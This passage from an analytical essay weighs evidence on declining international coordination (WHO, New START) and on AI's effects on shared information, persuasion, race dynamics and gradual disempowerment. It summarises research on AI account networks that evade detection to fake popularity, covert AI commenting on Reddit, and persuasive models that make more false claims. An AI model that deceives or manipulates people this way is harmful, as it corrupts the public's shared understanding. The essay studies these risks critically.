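States' actions give a mixed picture. The United States, which had usually been WHO's largest funder, dates its withdrawal from the organization to 22 January 2026, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, an article critical of the pandemic treaty. It also rejected changes that WHO's members made in 2024 to the International Health Regulations, the binding rules under which countries report outbreaks. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would leave WHO too.

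A withdrawal of this kind reduces coordination while it lasts, but a later government can reverse it. The United States had already given notice in July 2020, and a new president cancelled the withdrawal in January 2021, before it took effect. Rebuilding trust or replacing experienced staff would take much longer.

Most other countries have continued to make new rules. The Pandemic Agreement is a WHO treaty that will bind the countries that join, but none can join until members adopt its annex on sharing pathogens and vaccines. Negotiators missed the original deadline of May 2026, then ended two more weeks of talks on 13 November without a final text. Rebel News lists three more rounds between January and March 2027. Once the annex is adopted, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

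The dispute is still about who gets what in return for samples. Under the agreement, participating drug companies would offer WHO rapid access to about 20% of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments as they make them, with at least 10% of production as a donation. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post* describes a proposal by African governments that states or regions keep control of their pathogen samples and data. A manufacturer would need one contract with a country or regional centre to use them, and another with WHO to share the benefits.

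The talks have not broken down. After the September round, Ramakrishnan reported in *WHO* (2026), an article for the Third World Network, that delegates had not reached consensus but saw their positions converging. Both rich and poor countries described the atmosphere as calm. In October the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration that called for the negotiations to be concluded and for better disease monitoring. Such declarations are not binding, but they show that governments still want to be seen supporting the treaty.

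Slow progress is also normal. WHO's members asked for a thorough revision of the International Health Regulations in 1995 but adopted it only in 2005, after the SARS epidemic alarmed them. They began work on a pandemic treaty in December 2021 and adopted the main text three and a half years later. The missed deadline will hurt people if the next pandemic comes before the annex is ready, but given this record, it is hard to call the delay a sign of decline.

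### Agreements on nuclear weapons

Coordination has declined more clearly in arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. It also let each side carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory, and the two countries exchanged data about their forces.

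Verification broke down well before the limits ended. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The United States had already left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles had ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it. The two governments can no longer inspect each other's weapons as they once did, which is an example of the kind of lost ability that proponents of the argument about coordination need to show.

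Sources conflict on whether anything replaced New START. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* says Russia and the United States have neither a formal nor a tacit agreement to limit their arsenals. Russia had offered to keep to the old warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same. Russia says it never received a reply, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

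Agreement on a new treaty is harder because the United States wants it to include China, whose arsenal is growing. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* gives China more than 600 warheads and the United States and Russia more than 5,000 each. An equal limit at China's present level would require the United States and Russia to give up almost nine-tenths of their warheads, while one at their level would let China have about eight times as many as now. Any agreement between those extremes has to settle how much inequality each government will accept, the same issue that divided players in the threshold experiments.

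Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but announced no arms-control talks and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the statement set no ambitious goals. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that its pledge about nuclear war repeats one that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made in 1985. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought the summit could at best begin a process leading to sustained negotiations. For now the three powers are communicating, but they have no agreed limits on nuclear weapons and no way to verify them.

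But Reagan and Gorbachev's words also came before any of their treaties. They signed the agreement on intermediate-range missiles two years later, when the world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads. It now has about 12,000. The United States and the Soviet Union had no treaty limiting their long-range weapons before 1972, so the lapse of New START returns the two countries to a dangerous condition they once managed to leave. Some Cold War precautions also survive, including a 1971 agreement meant to stop an accident or misunderstanding from starting a nuclear war.

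### Whether the ability itself is falling

Cooperation has grown in some fields during the same period. The High Seas Treaty, which lets countries create protected areas in waters that belong to no state, came into force on 17 January 2026, five days before the United States withdrew from WHO. Canada accepted the changes to the International Health Regulations, which took effect there in May. Weather services still exchange observations every day, even when their governments are enemies. Such cooperation gets less news coverage than a great power leaving an organisation, so people who judge from headlines tend to overestimate the decline.

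These successes do not make up for the losses. A treaty on marine reserves is no help in a nuclear crisis, and the countries moving away from joint commitments include some whose cooperation matters most against the largest dangers. The evidence supports the claims that nuclear arms control has declined and that WHO has been seriously weakened, but not yet the broader claim that humanity is becoming less able to act together.

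Testing whether coordination is declining would require repeatedly measuring how long the same tasks take, such as how many days governments take to report a new outbreak, or how long a vaccine takes to reach the poorest countries once it exists. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB) has collected some such data, but its mandate ends in 2026. It has asked governments to set up a permanent, independent body to continue monitoring.

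## How AI could weaken shared information

To act together against a danger, people need a shared understanding of it, which AI could make harder to form. Researchers discuss this problem under the term "epistemic security". *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a society's ability to avert threats to the processes by which it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. Because the definition concerns processes, a country can be epistemically secure while most of its people are wrong about a new virus, as long as its laboratories and newspapers soon correct the mistake.

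*Tackling misinformation during crisis*, a report by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, came out of workshops that CSER ran with two partners. It lists the weaknesses that came up repeatedly. Hostile groups can spread falsehoods more easily than before. People have more information than they can attend to, so they miss essential messages. Closed communities reject whatever challenges their views. Language models and recommendation algorithms make it harder to judge a source.

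Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, argues that the level of epistemic security a society needs is rising, because it has to prepare for harder crises. On this view, a society could become less safe even if its information stays as good as ever. For example, a country can get through a normal flu season with half its people ignoring official advice, but it might not get through an engineered pandemic that way.

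### From fabricated content to failed joint action

Suppose engineers find that a dam above a city may burst within a day. AI could contribute to a failed evacuation as follows:

1. People have been posting fake flood videos for weeks, because AI makes them almost free to produce.
2. Local journalists cannot check them all, and residents cannot tell which are real.
3. An engineer publishes a genuine video of the crack, and the dam's owner says AI made it.
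4. Residents who follow different sources now disagree about whether the dam is damaged at all.
5. The authorities order an evacuation, and many people stay at home.

There is good evidence that AI lets propagandists produce more. *Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) studied a website tied to Russia that began using a language model in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and American readers found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

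In the third step, the dam's owner gains what researchers call the liar's dividend. Donald Trump tried to use it in August 2024, when he said a genuine photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the tactic on more than 15,000 Americans in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Dismissing a true scandal as misinformation helped politicians keep support when the evidence was a written report, but mostly didn't help when it was a video. Better fakes could change that, since the tactic depends on people knowing that a video might be fake.

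The last step has the least evidence behind it. In *Exploring epistemic security*, Seger imagines a text message warning of a nuclear strike on the nearest city, which the recipient suspects is fake. In January 2018, people in Hawaii received an official alert about a missile that did not exist, and officials took 38 minutes to correct it. Such false alarms can happen without AI, but they give people a reason to doubt the next alert. Rumours did obstruct the response to Hurricane Helene in 2024, when the US Federal Emergency Management Agency briefly stopped some door-to-door work in North Carolina because of threats against its staff. AI-generated pictures of the storm were circulating at the time, but most of the damaging rumours were ordinary text.

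### An early causal diagram

The idea that existing AI could raise existential risk is older than ChatGPT. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) set out to show that causal routes from AI to existential risk exist without any future capability. Their diagram has AI on the left, its effects on society in the middle and the recognised sources of existential risk on the right, connected by seven kinds of arrow.

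| Route | What it could make worse |
|---|---|
| AI arms race | Misaligned AI, and neglect of other dangers |
| War between great powers | Nuclear and biological risk |
| Malicious use of AI | Engineered pathogens, and disinformation on social media |
| Changes in collective behaviour through social media | Pandemics, climate change and political decisions |
| Surveillance | The chance of a lasting repressive regime |
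| Corporate lobbying and regulation | Political decisions |
| Energy used to train AI | Climate change |

Social media companies train recommendation algorithms to keep people looking at the screen, and content that makes people angry does this well. The two authors argue that this makes the public more polarised and less well informed. Elected representatives then refuse to compromise, so legislatures struggle to pass laws against serious dangers. In a pandemic, the public may also reject masks, quarantine or vaccines.

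The diagram shows which effects are possible but not how large they are. One arrow represents a war between great powers, and another represents the emissions from training AI. As an example of those emissions, the paper cites a language model that produced as much carbon dioxide as 125 return flights from New York to Beijing. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that tension between states may matter most because it affects five of the six sources of risk, but they call any such deduction "speculative at best". They also deliberately leave out most of the ways AI could reduce risk.

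Experiments since then give limited support to the social media route. Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, switched thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. The change had no detectable effect on polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered people's feeds on X so that they saw less hostile partisan content. After ten days, their feelings towards the other party had warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale. So an algorithm can affect hostility, but the effect is small over the periods tested so far, and neither experiment could measure the effect of a whole country using the same algorithm for fifteen years.

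### The Demos crisis scenarios

In September 2025, the British think tank Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, brought together 30 experts from universities, industry and government to work out how failures of information could start or worsen a crisis. Demos published the results in January 2026 as *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026).

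The experts developed four scenarios. In one, a far-right group carries out a chemical attack, and deepfakes blame a minority for it. In another, corrupted digital records and evidence that nobody can verify cause the legal system to break down. A third has a foreign technology superpower using its control of digital infrastructure against Britain. The fourth is a bank run, which Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, describes in detail:

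1. Hostile states gradually undermine confidence in British banks with exaggerated but plausible stories and disinformation.
2. Small but real thefts from bank accounts come to light, and the campaign presents them as proof of a cover-up.
3. People stop believing official reassurances. Panic spreads through social media and messaging apps, helped by deepfakes of trusted financial figures.
4. Banking systems fail because so many customers are moving their money at once.
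5. One bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, and the public takes this as confirmation that the banks are collapsing.

Much of this has happened separately. In 2019 a WhatsApp message claimed that Metro Bank was in financial difficulty and might close. According to *Banks grapple with social media risk*, customers queued at its branches to withdraw cash and empty their safety deposit boxes, although the bank was solvent. Its share price had been falling, which made the rumour believable. Scammers have used deepfakes of the consumer journalist Martin Lewis, and one victim put £76,000 into a fund that did not exist. According to Seger, only 43% of Britons consider the government trustworthy. Beall, Blask and Reynolds (2026) claim in *Narrative Integrity Risk* that coordinated market manipulation using AI is already well under way.

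Seger's other main precedent is the rioting that followed the killing of three girls in Southport in July 2024. Official information came slowly, and false stories about the attacker's identity spread in the meantime. Crowds then attacked mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers. But neither the Southport rumours nor the Metro Bank message needed AI, so these cases show that falsehoods can set off a panic, but not how much difference AI would make.

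The bank run is also less likely than the precedents suggest. Britain insures deposits up to £120,000 per person at each bank, so most customers would lose nothing even if the rumours were true. But insurance would not help if the payment systems stopped working, because customers who could not buy food would have a reason to panic even if their money was safe.

The experts looked for measures that would help in all four scenarios and settled on seven areas:

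- local and regional news
- media literacy
- ways to prove where content came from, such as digital signatures
- cybersecurity
- management of the risks from AI
- crisis protocols for online platforms
- government planning that covers failures of information as well as physical damage

Some measures against misinformation can backfire. Hoes and colleagues (2024) found that fact-checks and media literacy training in three countries made people more sceptical of true information as well as false. In a crisis, such measures could be worse than doing nothing if they make people doubt an evacuation order.

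A workshop like this is good at finding dependencies. Working through the bank run step by step shows, for example, that the Treasury would have to calm people through the same channels that are spreading the panic. It can also suggest where somebody could interrupt the sequence. It cannot show how likely the sequence is, and it may mislead people about that, because a more detailed story usually feels more believable even though each added detail makes it less probable.

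Seger says that similar workshops anticipated the communication failures of COVID-19. The newsletter distillations/constellations' *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026) also notes that one scenario from 2018 was a pandemic with widespread disinformation about its origin. This is modest evidence of foresight, because a pandemic was on nearly every list of likely disasters, and CSER's six scenarios also included an economic collapse and ethnic cleansing. Seger writes that the bank run has not happened only because the right combination of factors has not yet occurred. That claim cannot count as a prediction, because it is consistent with any number of years without a bank run.

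### How persuasive AI is

The evidence on persuasion is much stronger, because it comes from large randomised experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models had instructions to change the participants' minds. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after.

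The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by about 12 points compared with a control group. Conversations with AI were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, about two-fifths of the original effect remained.

Using personal information to tailor arguments to each person, which many people had feared would make AI persuasive, added less than one point to its effect. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked much better, but it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The researchers also trained a small open model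 that could run on a laptop to be about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. A company's safeguards on its best model would not stop people from using such a system.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

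| Persuader | Average change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI. Among listeners who initially opposed the position being argued, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

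The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

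AI could also change what people did. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a professional canvasser raised the average gift by about 7p and talking to AI raised it by 21p.

But when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

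### Networks of AI accounts

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder and colleagues warn that one operator could soon run many AI accounts that pretend to be separate people, each with its own memory and personality. The accounts could join communities, vary their wording to avoid detection and learn which messages work. They could then make a fringe opinion look popular. The article, by 22 researchers, does not measure what any such network has achieved.

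Some of the components needed to weaken shared information with AI already exist. For four months ending in early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where members invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and members credited them with changing a view over a hundred times. The researchers dropped their plan to publish after an outcry over the lack of consent, so nobody has properly reviewed the results. The results also may not apply elsewhere, because people on that forum are unusually willing to be persuaded.

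Accounts may also need little supervision to coordinate. Orlando and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network populated by language models, some of which were assigned to promote a campaign. Telling these agents who their teammates were made them amplify one another almost as effectively as letting them discuss strategy. It is unknown how the same agents would fare among real users, with a platform trying to remove them.

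### Why the effect may be small

Sceptics think this overstates the importance of the supply of falsehoods. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, point out that the internet already contained far more falsehoods than anyone could read. People see few of them because most prefer mainstream news, and those who seek out falsehoods can already find plenty. Making more would matter only if people wanted more or someone found a better way to get them seen.

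Grinberg and colleagues (2019) found that 1% of the American voters they followed on Twitter accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources during the 2016 election. Eady and colleagues (2023) found that exposure to Russia's influence campaign that year was similarly concentrated, and they found no measurable link between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes.

The 2024 elections were the first big test of generative AI, and they went better than many people had feared. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined 78 political deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive. They judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. OpenAI has also published reports on covert campaigns that used its models, and most of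 these campaigns attracted little attention from real people.

Persuasion in conversation faces a similar bottleneck. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and in both papers they question whether people would otherwise choose to spend ten minutes discussing politics with a chatbot. Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated that a campaign would pay $48–74 for each voter it persuaded with a chatbot, compared with about $100 by traditional methods, but that the traditional methods were much easier to expand. Opinions about well-known candidates are also harder to change. Lin and colleagues (2025) had Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot. A chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters by about four points on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters by less than two.

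This is a strong case against the claim that AI has already transformed politics, but a weaker guide to the future. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, so a chatbot company that wanted to influence them would already have an audience. Elections are also unusually hard to sway because voters have months to hear both sides. People may be easier to mislead when they have an hour to decide whether to flee a flood and no earlier opinion about the dam.

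### Whether changed opinions prevent joint action

AI could persuade people without making it harder for them to act together. The experiments measured how far individuals moved towards a given position, which could just as well be "get vaccinated". If AI moved everyone towards the same view, joint action would become easier. If two rival campaigns had equally good AI, their effects might largely cancel out.

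The harm from a shift in opinion depends partly on how many people have to cooperate. Measles stops spreading when about 95% of people are immune, so a fall in vaccination from 96% to 93% could cause outbreaks. A fall from 70% to 67% in the share of people who reduce their electricity use would hardly matter. Sometimes a small minority can do the damage. A few thousand people took part in the riots after Southport, so the finding that fake news reaches few people is not very reassuring in such cases, especially if those few are the angriest.

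Some kinds of joint action barely depend on public opinion. Diplomats can agree on limits to nuclear weapons while most citizens pay no attention. But in the United States, a treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block it, and they may do so if their voters believe the treaty is a trick.

Networks of fake accounts could stop people from cooperating without changing anyone's view of the danger. In the stag hunt described earlier, each side cooperates only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. Suppose the same threshold applies in a town where everyone wants to stay home during an epidemic if most others do. Everyone puts the chance of that at 60%, so they stay home. If fake accounts boasting about parties lower the estimate to 45%, everyone goes out, and a survey about the disease alone would not detect any change. This mechanism fits the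 association between trust and COVID-19 infections better than false beliefs about the virus do. However, hardly anyone has measured whether AI accounts can shift such expectations, and the persuasion experiments did not test this.

Lasting harm would also require repeated exposure, since the effect of a single conversation mostly wears off, and this would fit the accumulative hypothesis. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) likewise treats the erosion of shared knowledge as a cumulative risk that could arise without any one system behaving badly. No experiment has followed people through years of contact with persuasive AI.

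### How AI could help people agree

The abilities that make AI persuasive could also help people find common ground. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Small groups of British participants wrote their views on a divisive question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the statement with the best predicted support, the members criticised it, and the language model revised it.

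More than 5,000 people took part in the research. They preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements also gave the minority's criticisms more weight than its share of the group. But the human mediators were other participants, not professionals, and the system did not check whether what participants wrote was true, so it could help a misinformed group agree on a mistake.

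Getting people to use such a system may be difficult. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,850 Germans about taking part in discussions run either by people or by AI. They were less willing to join the AI version and expected it to be worse. These differences were smaller among people with a favourable view of AI, so discussions run by AI could attract an unrepresentative group, whose conclusions would be easier for others to dismiss.

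AI can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had Americans talk with a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect persisted two months later. In experiments published in 2026, Costello and colleagues found that a chatbot was about as good at talking people into a conspiracy theory as out of one. When they told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theories. If this holds more widely, rules requiring chatbots to be accurate would favour the truth without anyone having to decide which opinions chatbots may defend.

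AI fact-checking may not work well enough in an emergency. Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026) quotes Sam Stockwell of CETaS, who thinks that AI can strengthen democracies in a crisis as well as threaten them. His colleagues plan to study how it could help with debunking. But in an earlier study, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people news headlines with fact-checks by ChatGPT, which correctly identified 90% of the false headlines. The fact-checks did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When ChatGPT labelled a true headline as false, people believed the headline less, and when it labelled a false headline as uncertain, they believed it more. During a new outbreak or an attack, when reliable information is scarce, a chatbot would have to give uncertain answers much more often.

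## AI competition, institutions and the attempts to slow down

AI could also make joint action harder without deceiving anyone, by changing what companies and governments gain or lose from being careful.

### Structural risk

Analysts often divide the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone deliberately does harm with it, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Such changes can cause harm even if every system works as designed and nobody misuses one.

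One historical example is the railways of 1914. According to one prominent interpretation, Europe's interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though the trains worked as their builders intended. Historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered.

AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state feels safe as long as enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to strike back. If AI helped a rival track its submarines and mobile missiles, that state might fear losing them and escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think this possibility deserves attention but say it remains to be seen how plausible it is.

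Incentives also affect how people build AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Either better engineers or less pressure on them might have helped prevent the crash.

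The crash was also an accident in the ordinary sense, and most disasters combine bad incentives with incompetence or malice. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category of risks in which structure is "especially important" would have vague boundaries. It is therefore more useful to ask how structure contributes to any given danger than to treat structural risks as a separate class.

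### Why a race makes developers less careful

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 100. If they work at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning it. If only one skips safety tests to go faster, it wins 90% of the time. But each developer that goes fast adds a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The table shows the average results, with A's first.

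| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50, 50 | 9, 81 |
| A goes fast | 81, 9 | 40, 40 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Both go fast, and they end up with 40 each and a 20% chance of catastrophe.

Greater danger alone does surprisingly little to restore caution. Going fast remains the better choice until each fast developer adds more than a 44% chance of catastrophe, because all a developer stands to lose is a prize it might not have won anyway. If it also counts the catastrophe as a loss of L in its own right, it goes fast only when

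x(90 + L) < 40

where x is the chance of catastrophe that each fast developer adds. With x at 10%, developers become careful once L is above 310, or about three times the value of the market. Making speed less decisive also helps. If a fast developer beat a careful one only 60% of the time, both would be careful whenever x was above one in six, even with L at zero.

People playing AI race games seem to respond more to their rivals than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Under the rules given in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and unsafe choices add to the chance that the company loses everything it has earned.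 Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their hypothesis that choices would differ between risk levels. Unsafe choices instead followed from how participants had started, what their opponents did and the fear of falling behind.

In that game, though, a careless company endangered only itself. A real developer could also endanger its rivals and everyone else, so it has less reason to be careful than the players had.

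*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a race speeds up AI development. In the model, three companies divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. They start when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and finish when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

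Most of the pressure to race in the model comes from the wish to beat rivals. The companies also prefer earlier profits, but only by 0.25% a month, and each counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds. If no prize were at stake, a company would therefore accept a month's delay that lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0075 (three times 0.25%). At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower it by 0.083, out of a total of 1.39, which is well above that threshold.

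But Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the competition so that companies would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore cannot show that real companies compete this hard. It is more useful for comparing remedies. By its formula, a 69-month period means that companies spend about 0.06% of their computing power on making AI more capable, so the common rule would nearly halt that work. If only one company followed the rule, the others would slow down, but by less. If all of them kept racing but spent 25% of their computing power on safety, up from 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%.

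### When rivals might restrain themselves

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result with a model in which two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. A disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of a safety threshold, which advances at a steady rate. It would end both firms' profits for good.

Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both keep to the threshold. Keeping to it then lowers their growth by 5 points a year, which is worthwhile if racing carries more than a 5% annual risk of disaster. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low enough, and it stops being stable when the risk is high enough. In between, the firms may settle into either racing or restraint, so each needs assurance that the other will show restraint, as in a stag hunt.

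Firms that care only about money could therefore slow down without government intervention, but only if the danger to their own profits is large. In this example, they would still race if the annual risk of disaster were 3%, which amounts to about a one in four chance over ten years. Most people would presumably find that risk intolerable.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not see an advance for months. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer this delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before anyone responds, and the more tempting it is to break away.

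Others dispute that racing is worthwhile at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual prisoner's dilemma between states but rejects its payoffs, because racing provokes rivals to race and the winner may gain less than it hopes. Sienicki and Sienicki add that competition need not reduce safety, because legal liability and the benefits of reliable systems can give developers reasons to improve it. A bank, for instance, will not buy software that leaks its customers' details. But customers reward protection against failures they have seen, which do not include a global catastrophe caused by AI.

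### Dasdan's five conditions

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, takes a much darker view. His title refers to John Maynard Keynes's prediction in 1930 that people would eventually work 15 hours a week. Workers now produce about eight times as much per hour, but Dasdan argues that a firm that cut its hours alone would lose business to the others. He thinks AI development has the same structure, which he calls a structural tragedy and defines by five conditions:

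- Several independent parties make the decisions, and none can solve the problem alone.
- Each can hold back or press ahead, and pressing ahead harms the others.
- Pressing ahead pays better whatever the others do.
- Everyone would be better off if all held back than if all pressed ahead.
- Serious obstacles prevent anyone from enforcing an agreement.

Dasdan proves that if all five conditions hold, the only stable outcome is for everyone to press ahead. This is close to a restatement of the prisoner's dilemma, and it assumes the remedies are unavailable, so the important question is whether AI development meets the conditions.

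He adds the "critical caveat" that universal restraint is better for everyone only if catastrophe is likely and severe enough to outweigh what a winner could gain, and if developers take that risk into account. He admits that the claim about developers is the weaker of the two. If they ignore the danger, he says, the race would still waste money on duplicated research and bidding wars for staff, but less would be at stake.

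The caveat weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. As developers give more weight to a catastrophe, they would gain more from mutual restraint, but pressing ahead is less often in their individual interest. In the payoff example above, developers who care enough about the catastrophe become careful without any agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms likewise stop racing when the danger is high enough. The tragedy therefore has its full force only if developers care about the danger, but not enough to become careful on their own.

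Dasdan also counts bank runs among his tragedies, although a depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in the bank has no reason to withdraw. A run is therefore a failed stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do too. Deposit insurance largely solved the problem. If AI development is more like a bank run than a prisoner's dilemma, reliable assurance that others will cooperate could help a good deal.

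He is probably right that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons in some respects. Companies and armies can use the same research, and a copied program is harder for inspectors to find than a uranium enrichment plant. But his "Tragedy Index" makes the comparison look more precise than it is. He says AI is orders of magnitude harder to coordinate than climate change, but his own scores are about 4,000 for AI and 1,000 for climate change, a difference of about four times.

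### Institutions that no longer need people

Competition could also weaken the institutions people use to act together. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins with two reasons why markets and governments serve people fairly well. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the institutions depend on people to function. About 60% of American national output goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so companies have to hire people and sell to them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

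If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, companies and states that keep people in charge will fall behind those that don't. Workers then lose their wages and the power to strike, and a state that depends on taxes from AI companies has little reason to listen to its citizens. These changes can happen without any AI system seeking power, and they reinforce one another because companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

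Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which could make it harder for citizens to organise. Opponents of automation would probably also be divided, since anyone who owned shares in AI companies would profit from each step of it.

Gradual disempowerment still differs from coordination failure, in which people cannot agree on a joint response or keep to it. Disempowered people may act together and have no effect. Every worker in a country could join a strike, for example, but a fully automated economy would carry on without them. On this thesis, the permanent loss of influence would itself be the catastrophe, so no separate pathogen or war is needed.

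Kulveit and colleagues also offer a reason why the loss might be permanent, which is missing from the case for coordination failure as a catastrophe in itself. The worst governments of the past still relied on people to grow food, fight and keep order. They think this reliance gave people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic human needs. A state that relied on machines could neglect its people for much longer.

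### Whether people would have time to respond

Tom Davidson, who studies AI risk at the research organisation Forethought, finds most of this unconvincing unless AI is misaligned. He argues that people would still own the machines even if nobody earned wages, so he expects a few people to end up with power instead of everyone losing it. He guessed that humans losing all power even though alignment had been solved was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

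His other objections are about coordination. A gradual process gives people time to see what is happening and respond, while a sudden takeover might be over before they understood it. Only dozens of people control the leading states and AI companies. If they had truthful AI advisers to warn them, he thinks, they would have every reason to reach an agreement, and because they deal with one another repeatedly, they could keep it.

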